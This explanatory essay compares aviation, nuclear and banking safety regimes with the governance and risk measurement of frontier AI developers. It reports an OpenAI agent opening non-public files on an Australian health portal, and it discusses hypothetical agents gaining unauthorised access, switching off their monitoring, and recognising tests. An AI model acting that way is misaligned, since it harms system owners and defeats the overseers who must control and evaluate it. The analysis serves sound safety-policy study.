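A safety officer can be senior and well paid without being the executive who answers for safety, as with OpenAI's head of preparedness. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 at $550,000 plus equity, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the work included testing models' capabilities, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions. The holder has a lot of influence, but if they want to delay a release for more tests and the chief executive disagrees, the chief executive decides.

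The safety officer's place in the company also matters. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that the safety department now answers to a vice-president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that merging research and safety would involve safety engineers earlier in decisions about designing and launching models. This is reasonable, since a problem is easier to fix before anyone has built the product around it. But one executive now has to push research forward and supervise the people who might slow it down. Annex 19 tries to avoid such conflicts of interest in a safety manager's job.

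Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than a typical adviser. The officer approves decisions about developing and deploying models, and checks that major contracts comply with the Responsible Scaling Policy and that the policy's implementation has enough resources. Employees can report possible violations to the officer, or to at least one executive who does not work for the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a summary of these reports every quarter, and Anthropic promises to tell it promptly about any confirmed violation involving a material safety risk.

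The officer's independence is less certain. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, took the job in 2024. He can probably argue with Amodei more freely than a hired safety manager could, but he also has a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 242 million shares for Kaplan and 245 million for Amodei, including some stock options. At the late-November price of $99, each holding would be worth about $24 billion, so a safety decision that lowered the share price by 1% would cost each man about $240 million on paper. Investors do not always punish caution, however. The shares rose 8% on the day Amodei announced the delay, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

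### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed provisions on responsibility. It is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and it gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 8, a developer must define who is responsible for managing systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. The code separates four tasks:

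- overseeing how the company manages risk, which a board committee could do
- owning the risk, which belongs with executives who run activities such as research or product development
- supporting and monitoring the work of those executives
- providing assurance, such as internal audits, that the system works

A company can satisfy this measure by following the code's suggested arrangement, in which the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety would therefore be a poor choice to monitor risk, although OpenAI could give that role to somebody else.

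Part 5 concentrates control in one person, while the EU code divides the work so that people can check one another. The code asks developers to give those responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, but it does not require one person to control all of these resources. The two approaches are compatible, because a chief executive could answer for the whole system while other executives own and monitor particular risks.

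California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to describe "internal governance practices" that ensure they carry out their safety processes. It does not require them to name an executive. They must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors every quarter. Part 5 does not require airlines to inform their directors in this way, so California's law is stronger on this point.

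The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel" responsible for compliance. This came closer to requiring an accountable executive, but several people could share the job, and none needed control of the budget. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the June wording is a poor guide to what developers must do when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

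President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but did not mention a named executive. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and they do not include a named executive either. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

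OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns responsibility without naming anybody. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU code. The framework makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with SB 53 and another, in Ireland, for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. A regulator can use this to identify which company to sue, but employees cannot learn from it which person must act on a warning.

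### Self-driving cars after the Uber crash

Self-driving cars are a useful case between aviation and AI. Their developers were young software businesses without a long accident record, and for years they tested the cars on public roads under few specific rules.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software repeatedly changed how it classified her and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. The safety driver was watching her phone, and Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

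In its 2019 report, the NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that poor risk assessment and supervision at Uber had contributed, and blamed both on an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan at the time of the crash. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish implementing an SMS with the same four components used in aviation.

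Uber had already changed a lot by then. When it resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored them with cameras and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also hired a former federal vehicle safety official to run its safety work, appointed outside advisers and began building an SMS. Several of these changes addressed direct causes of the crash, and Uber could have made them without an SMS. In January 2021, it sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, which has since described an SMS of its own. The sale came too soon to tell whether Uber's SMS had prevented another death.

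Other developers adopted the idea. In 2021, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on adapting an SMS to tests of automated vehicles. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, described its SMS in a 2022 safety report. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because, it said, Cruise had not properly disclosed the dragging. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

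The Cruise case suggests that an SMS does little good if senior leaders handle bad news badly. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The case also shows how much a permit matters. When California took Cruise's permit away, the chief executive faced consequences that a better organisation chart would not have produced.

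Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the safety information it supplies. That person can be prosecuted if the company withholds the information or gives false information. This job is much narrower than an accountable executive's, but AI regulators could copy it more easily, because a court can usually establish whether a statement was false even when people disagree about how safe the product is.

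### The Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Before OpenAI told it, the government had no reason to check which files the agent had opened, fix the weakness or warn anyone affected.

If OpenAI's chief executive had held Part 5's duties at the time, he would have had to review safety performance regularly wherever the company ran agents. These duties might have shortened the period between June and August, but only if he had asked how the company would know when an agent entered a system it should not have. If he had learned that nobody checked the records for weeks, he could have paid for more monitoring. OpenAI has since announced that it monitors all internal deployments in which models use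 tools, and that it believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. Both measures cost money and slow researchers down, so they need the support of somebody with authority over research and its budget.

Part 5 would have done less to shorten the wait after OpenAI found out. It requires a company to notify other organisations about a hazard only if they contribute to the safety of its products or services, and an Australian health department does not contribute to the safety of OpenAI's agents. It also sets no deadline for these notices.

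SB 53 probably would not have helped either. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but defines such incidents narrowly, mainly as those involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The report would also go to California's emergency services office, so it would be of little immediate use to a health department in Australia.

A fixed deadline would have made the biggest difference. European data protection law, for example, gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities of many personal data breaches. If OpenAI had followed a similar rule for its agents and had learned of the intrusion on 31 August, it would have had to notify Australia by 3 September, a week earlier than it did. An early notice might have been incomplete, since engineers may need weeks to work out what an agent did, but the portal's operators could have started their own search.

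A named executive would still have been useful because someone would have been responsible for the decision to wait. If company policy required staff to send every such case to the executive within a day, a record would show when he learned of it and what he decided. Without that record, lawyers, security staff and researchers can each say they were waiting for someone else. OpenAI's chief executive already had the authority to notify Australia in August, so giving him a new title would have changed little without a deadline and a duty to keep the record.

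### No certificate to lose

AI developers in the United States face nothing comparable to the FAA's power to ground an airline. The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* links to a report that Anthropic had $16 billion in sales in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every 16 minutes.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. They are the closest equivalent to an aviation regulator's power to act against a certificate, but they apply only to the EU market, and the company can keep using the model elsewhere.

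A licence would create a similar threat at home and would also settle what the executive is responsible for. The government could license companies to train or release models above a certain capability, and each licence could name the person responsible for complying with it. Before training continued, that person could sign a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It accepted that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

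The main difficulty is that a regulator would have to know when to refuse a license. The FAA can check whether an aircraft meets a long list of tested requirements, but an AI regulator would often have to rely on the developer's own experts. Licensing could also protect the largest companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford the paperwork. A government might also hesitate to suspend a company whose models run in thousands of businesses, as the FAA might hesitate to ground a large airline.

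There is also a political obstacle. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress in 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that the bill would prevent states from blocking dangerous AI systems and make it extremely hard for the federal government to do so. Amodei has replied to Calvin's criticisms at length and pointed to costly decisions Anthropic has made for safety. But if Calvin has read the draft correctly, it would leave the United States without a credible equivalent of suspending a certificate.

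Outside auditors could supply part of what is missing. Anthropic promises to commission a roughly annual review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. It must also get a fuller outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the trust that oversees Anthropic has also been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. These are good terms, but auditors can only report what they find and cannot stop a release. Anthropic's board could also remove the requirement by changing the policy after consulting the trust.

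### Can anyone overrule the founders?

If the accountable executive is the chief executive, only the board or the owners can discipline him from inside the company. At Anthropic, the founders have a lot of influence over both. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's stock market filing, says the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including the election of some directors. They vote through a separate company in which each continuing founder has one vote. If a simple majority decides, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three of the other six to agree with him. One of those six is his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board.

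The main check on Amodei is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, but it cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit explains. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would. This could work if the trustees had lost confidence in him for good, but it is too slow for a disagreement about next week's release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also doubts that the trust is an AI safety body rather than one for good governance in general.

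The board and the trust can have a more direct role if Anthropic justifies a risky model by arguing that it adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If that argument plays a "major role" in the decision to proceed, both bodies must approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the condition more broadly, as covering decisions based "partly" on such an argument. The difference matters because the chief executive and the officer would usually be the first to judge whether the argument played a major or minor role.

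OpenAI's board has more explicit power over individual decisions, since it can reverse the chief executive's decision on a model and order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that preserved the committee's power to halt a release, which gives the arrangement some outside support that Anthropic's policy lacks.

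A board may have the power to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to use it effectively. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days, with most of the directors who had dismissed him leaving the board. The board had not given a safety incident as its reason, so the episode does not show what would happen after one. But directors now know that they could lose the company if they dismiss a popular chief executive. They might find it easier to halt a single release, which is a smaller step.

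Votes at Alphabet are similarly concentrated. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control a narrow majority, although neither is its chief executive. If directors failed to act on a danger at Google DeepMind, the two could replace them or keep them on the board.

None of this is a good argument against naming the chief executive. A founder who controls the board has even more power over safety than an ordinary chief executive, so it would be odd to give formal responsibility to someone with less. But that board cannot be the only body that holds the founder to account.

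### One person to blame

Naming one person could encourage a company to let that person take the blame and change nothing else. But in the Uber case, someone near the bottom was punished. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had been watching her phone, but other people had decided to switch off the emergency braking and remove the second person from the car. An accountable executive would at least have given investigators somebody senior to question about those decisions.

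Britain has tried to solve this problem in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers often avoided blame by pointing to collective decisions or claiming ignorance. The senior managers regime, which began in March 2016, requires a regulator to approve a bank's most senior managers before they start work. Each has a written statement of what he or she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

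The reasonable-steps test is the best reply to the worry about scapegoats. A manager who asked sensible questions and paid for sensible controls but was unlucky should have a good defence. The government planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

The evidence on the regime's effects is encouraging but weak. In December 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, published an evaluation in which about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to sound positive when their supervisor asks. Like the workplace surveys in Thomas's review of safety management, the evaluation relied on people's opinions of their own organisations. It did not show that banks had become less likely to fail. The regime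 also burdens firms, and in 2025 the government proposed changes that it hoped would halve that burden.

Regulators have punished few people. The best-known case about a technical failure involved TSB, a British bank. In April 2018, it moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready. Something similar might happen at an AI developer, where the person approving a release has to rely on assurances from technical staff. The case shows that a regulator can examine whether somebody questioned such assurances properly, and that the blame can stop one level below the chief executive when several managers are each responsible for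 their own area.

Personal liability could also make executives less willing to hear bad news or put it in writing. A regulator can reduce this risk by treating deliberate ignorance as a failure to take reasonable steps, and by being more lenient with executives who report problems promptly. An AI developer should probably make its chief executive answerable for the whole system and name a few other managers to answer for parts of it, such as security or the monitoring of agents. The chief executive should remain responsible for whether those managers have enough money, staff and time, because they don't control these themselves.

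## Why can AI catastrophes not be tracked the way aviation tracks accidents?

A single airline cannot measure its risk by counting its own fatal accidents either, because they are too rare. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year, with a risk of one fatal accident per 5 million flights, should expect an average of one a decade. The chance of ten years without one is about 37%. If the risk were twice as high, that chance would still be about 14%, so the accountable executive can learn very little about the airline's risk from a decade without a fatal accident.

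Aviation gets useful accident statistics by pooling the records of every airline. According to ICAO, airlines made 38 million scheduled flights in 2025 and had 85 accidents, compared with 95 in 2024. That small fall could easily be due to chance. But if the true accident rate halved, the yearly count would drop from 95 to about 48, which is far too large a change to be due to chance.

Fatal accidents are difficult to track even on this scale. ICAO counted ten in 2024 and four in 2025, and describes this as a 60% fall in the rate. Even if the risk had been the same in both years, there was about an 18% chance of a split at least this uneven. The airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), defines accidents differently and recorded a rise, from seven to eight. IATA (2026) also reports five-year averages, which are more informative, of one fatal accident per 3.5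 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. With about six fatal accidents a year, the industry needs roughly five years of data before a change and another five after it to be confident that the rate has halved.

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and none has had a catastrophe to count. Pooling their records would therefore help with tracking smaller incidents but not catastrophes.

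### What a clean record can prove

A record without catastrophes is some evidence of safety. To see how much, suppose that each trial has a chance p of a catastrophe and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

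p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have had no disasters in more than 30 operations. After 100 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3%, but not that it is below 1%.

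For AI, a trial could be one developer working for one year. Showing that the annual risk is below 1 in 1,000 per developer would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years for ten developers. Even if ten developers only just met that standard, they would have almost a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a decade.

Suppose instead that five developers have each worked for four years without a catastrophe. With only 20 developer-years, the exact formula is better than the shortcut, and it gives an upper limit of 14% a year. The record cannot rule out a risk that high, though the actual risk may be lower.

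The same record is more useful for ruling out high risks than for distinguishing between low ones. If the annual risk were 1 in 10, the chance of 20 developer-years without a catastrophe would be 12%. At 1 in 1,000 it would be 98%, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 99.8%. Somebody who expected a catastrophe almost every year should therefore have become less worried, but the record barely helps in choosing between the two lower risks.

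Counting each agent run as a trial, instead of each year, gives a developer far more trials but doesn't lower the limit on next year's risk. A developer's agents might complete perhaps 100 million runs a year. One year without a catastrophe would then put the risk below 3 in 100 million per run. At that limit, another 100 million runs next year would still produce an average of three catastrophes.

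Any more precise estimate depends partly on what people believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should state those beliefs openly, because supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting recommendations. It also warns that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. This advice is sensible, but AI experts disagree so much about the risk of catastrophe that stating their beliefs would not bring their estimates together.

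### The same limit for software

Software engineers have had this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

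Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common ones appear first. Butler and Finelli of NASA used test results from one program to project that its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what failure-free running proves. If testers start with no knowledge of a program and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

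t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If testers have no other reason to trust a program, 1,000 hours without a failure give only an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, they would first have to observe a billion. They could test for less time if they already had good reasons to trust the program, but then most of their confidence would come from those reasons and not from the test. Engineers can gain some of that trust by keeping designs simple and changing as little as possible between versions. AI developers can do much less of this, since they don't design a model's behaviour line by line.

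Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make few decisions but that testers can run quickly. If a system makes one decision a day, testers running ten tests a second could check it in about 1.3 years. AI developers might try something similar, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. To show that fewer than 1 in a billion runs end in disaster, they would need 3 billion test runs without a disaster. At 10 cents a run, these would cost $300 million, which a large developer could afford.

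Designing the tests and judging their results would be a bigger obstacle than the cost. A person or another program would have to judge whether each run was harmless. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one user to another. A test designer would have to anticipate what millions of customers, including criminals, will ask a model to do.

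### Counting the steps before an accident

Aviation partly avoids the shortage of accidents by counting precursors. If an organisation knows how often each type of precursor occurs and how often that type leads to an accident, it can estimate its risk without waiting for one:

expected accidents = Σ (frequency of each precursor × chance that one becomes an accident)

The Σ means adding up the results for all precursor types. To avoid counting the same accident twice, the organisation has to put each path to an accident under only one type.

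The airline in the earlier example flies 60,000 approaches a year, of which 14 per 1,000, or 840, are unstable. It has probably never had a runway excursion, so it must use the worldwide record to estimate how often an unstable approach leads to one. If all 38 million flights in 2025 had the same rate, about 532,000 approaches were unstable. ICAO counted seven accidents related to runway excursions that year. If all seven followed unstable approaches, the chance of an unstable approach leading to such an accident was 7 in 532,000, or about 1 in 76,000. The airline should then expect 840 ÷ 76,000 = 0.011 of these accidents a year, or one every 90 years.

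This estimate is rough because the rate of 14 per 1,000 is invented, and some excursions happen during take-off or after a stable approach. Seven is also a small number, and a true average between about 3 and 14 a year could plausibly have produced it. But that range only puts the chance between 1 in 190,000 and 1 in 37,000, a factor of five. If the airline reaches its target of 12 per 1,000, it will see 120 fewer unstable approaches a year in its own data. Its expected number of excursions will fall by a seventh, a change too small for it ever to detect in its accident record.

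Suppose an AI developer's agents get into computer systems without permission 200 times a year. The developer can count these events, but nobody has a worldwide record of how often such an event leads to a catastrophe. One expert might put the chance at 1 in 100 million, because people nearly always notice and stop the agent. Another might say 1 in 100, because a capable agent could use its access to copy itself or attack something important.

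| Chance that one event becomes a catastrophe | Expected catastrophes a year | Average time between catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000002 | 500,000 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 6 months |

The estimates differ by a factor of a million, even though everybody agrees on the count. A clean record rules out only the highest estimates. After five years and 1,000 such events without a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the chance below 3 in 1,000, but the remaining estimates would still differ by a factor of 300,000.

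The count can still show a developer whether one kind of risk is rising or falling, even if the developer doesn't know how large that risk is. If the chance that an event escalates stays the same, halving the number of events halves the risk from them, whatever that chance is.

Tracking risk through precursors becomes harder when there is more than one type. Suppose unauthorised access falls from 200 cases a year to 100, while cases in which an agent switches off its own monitoring rise from 5 to 10. If both types are equally dangerous, the total risk has fallen by 46%. If switching off monitoring is 100 times as dangerous, the total risk has risen by 57%. An airline can use accident data to work out how dangerous each type is, but an AI developer would have to rely on judgement.

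Using the most cautious figure for every type would make the total too pessimistic. Suppose a developer has seen ten types of precursor 100 times each, without a catastrophe. Under the rule of three, the chance of escalation could be as high as 3% for each type, which would mean three catastrophes per type, or 30 in total, over the same period. Applied to all 1,000 events together, the rule gives a limit of only about three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several pessimistic limits produces a result much more pessimistic than intended.

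The developer also has to decide which events to count. In *The Opportunity of Precursors*, Bagian (2004), who worked on patient safety for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes how hindsight makes warnings look obvious after a disaster. Beforehand, staff at any large project have many worrying events to choose from. Aviation investigators can find out which events mattered by working backwards from hundreds of crashes, but AI researchers have no past catastrophe to study.

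### How the nuclear regulator measures near misses

American nuclear reactors very rarely suffer core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has therefore run a programme since 1979 that calculates how close less serious events came to causing core damage. This is probably the best existing model for an industry that has too few accidents to track safety by counting them.

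The law requires nuclear plants to report certain events to the NRC, whose staff screen every report. They analyse the more worrying events, often with a computer model of that plant. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If an event such as a loss of grid power disturbed the reactor, staff calculate the probability that it would lead to core damage. If safety equipment was out of action but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

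Suppose a plant loses power from the grid and has three emergency generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the generators fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a million. If the operators then have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to cool the core another way, the probability of core damage is 1 in 10 million. A real model includes far more equipment and ways for it to fail. When one of the South Texas reactors lost grid power in July 2024, for example, the NRC calculated a core damage probability of 4 in a million.

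An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. The NRC classes a precursor as important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000. For events that disturb the reactor, some plants have a higher threshold so that routine shutdowns do not count.

An event's calculated risk does not always match how alarming it looks. In 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and took 41 minutes to put out. The NRC calculated a core damage probability of 6 in a million, which was below that plant's threshold. A faulty emergency generator at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023 would have attracted much less attention, but it raised the probability of core damage at one reactor by 10 in a million. An AI developer that ranked incidents by publicity could easily prioritize the wrong one.

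Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, nine of which were precursors. They identified a tenth through an inspection. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would weight all 74 equally, even though each of those two carried, on average, about 67 times as much risk as each of the others.

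Hunter found no statistically significant trend in the total and took this as a sign that the plants and the NRC were managing risk effectively. That conclusion is a little too confident, because with only about seven precursors a year, a moderate increase could go undetected. The report also records 16 precursors involving emergency generators in three years, equal to the highest number in the programme's history.

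AI developers could copy much of the procedure. A central body could collect reports from every developer, screen them all the same way and publish the results. Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster* contrasts the NRC's central programme with industries in which each company or site runs its own. A central body would suit AI better, because few incidents are recorded and each developer sees only some of them.

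The calculation would be much harder to copy. Engineers know which pumps and generators a reactor needs, and they have failure records for similar equipment at many plants. Nobody has a comparable model of the steps between an agent's unauthorised access and mass casualties. The NRC simplifies the calculation by stopping at core damage, which need not harm the public. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but little radiation escaped. An AI regulator could choose an earlier endpoint too, such as a model running on computers that its developer does not control. That would leave fewer steps to estimate, although experts might still disagree about each one.

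### Four assumptions behind the formula

The precursor formula relies on four assumptions about the system, so it can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. None of them holds perfectly in aviation, and each is harder to rely on for AI.

| Assumption | In aviation | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and major events share causes | True for some precursors, but not for many common accidents | Unknown, because no catastrophe has happened |
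| The system stays the same | Mostly true, but new designs and threats can change the risk | Fails with each new generation of models |
| Failures are independent | Mostly true between flights, but not if aircraft share a design fault | Fails between copies of one model and is doubtful between models |
| The system behaves the same when tested | True for aircraft, less so for their crews | May fail, because a model might recognise the test |

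### Minor accidents and disasters

The best-known claim about minor and major accidents comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents of any kind.

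Heinrich's ratio referred to accidents of the same kind. For example, a worker who keeps tripping on a broken step will usually be unhurt but might one day break a hip. The safety consultant Fred Manuele could not trace Heinrich's original records, and he and other critics argue that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Elliott and colleagues found a weak link between minor injuries and disasters, which supports the critics.

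The standard example is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, many of them in or near temporary offices close to the unit, and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had relied on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. That rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls, so it was a poor guide to whether the refinery could keep its chemicals contained.

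Texas City had better precursors that could have been counted. The same vent system had released flammable vapour at least eight times in the previous ten years, and operators had often let the liquid in the tower rise too high during earlier restarts. The accident is therefore a good argument against counting the wrong minor events, but not against counting precursors.

Aviation has a milder version of this problem. IATA lists tail strikes, landing gear problems, runway excursions and ground damage as the most common accidents of 2025. Loss of control in flight is a leading cause of death, but IATA recorded no such accidents that year. An airline that stopped its ground vehicles from hitting parked aircraft would improve its accident rate without making loss of control less likely. Deaths also depend heavily on a few accidents. ICAO says one crash caused 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025, which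 helps explain why deaths rose while fatal accidents fell.

For AI, the equivalent of a worker's fall might be a chatbot insulting a customer. A developer could eliminate insults and learn nothing about whether its agents would help somebody build a biological weapon. An agent evading its developer's controls looks more like the vapour releases at Texas City, because many imagined catastrophes would include that step. But engineers know from chemistry that vapour can explode, while the link between evading controls and mass casualties still rests mostly on argument.

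### A system that keeps changing

The formula uses past events to estimate future risk, so it works only if the chance that a precursor becomes an accident stays roughly the same. Airliners suit it quite well because airlines fly the same aircraft types for decades, and a wet runway is about as slippery as it was ten years ago.

Even so, the risk can change quickly. IATA says reports of GPS spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. Old data on navigation errors would be a poor guide to the danger on routes where spoofing occurs. Spoofing is also usually deliberate, and someone who wants to cause harm can look for situations where a small error does the most damage.

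Both problems are worse for AI. Suppose a new model gains unauthorised access half as often as the old one, but is three times as likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. The indicator would halve, while the risk would rise by half. A more capable model could easily have this effect, because it might make fewer careless mistakes and make better use of the access it gets. Criminals can also search for weaknesses in a model and share the ones they find, so a rare failure can become common within days.

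Correcting a problem can change the system too. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a software fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. Testers can regain confidence only by running the corrected program for a long time without a failure. AI developers often train a replacement before they have had time for such a run.

### Copies that fail together

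Flight accidents are mostly independent of one another. A tired crew landing too fast in Denver has no effect on a crew in Lisbon. Worldwide accident statistics depend on this independence, which makes 38 million flights close to 38 million separate trials. A design fault can cause several accidents, as the two 737 MAX crashes showed, but regulators could ground the aircraft after the second.

Copies of an AI model share all their faults, so a million clean runs of one model provide much less evidence than a million runs of unrelated systems, especially if most customers ask for similar things. Developers also use similar methods and training data, so even 3,000 developer-years would not be 3,000 independent trials.

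Independence matters for safeguards as well. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in 1 run in 1,000, and a second model that monitors it misses 1 dangerous action in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in a million runs. But if the monitor misses 1 in 10 of the dangerous actions this agent attempts, perhaps because both models learned from the same data, one gets through every 10,000 runs, which is 100 times as often.

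Evidence from ordinary software suggests that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. When the researchers ran each version on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are harder, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. Several versions were still better than one, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

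Testing may not reveal joint failures in time. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that fail together once every 10 million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure and could wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

### A system that may recognise a test

An aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Pilots may fly more carefully when an auditor sits behind them, but an airline can check this against its flight recordings.

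Other machines have behaved differently in tests than in normal use. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in millions of its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and turn the pollution controls fully on. The cars emitted far more on the road, which even thousands of clean laboratory results would not have revealed.

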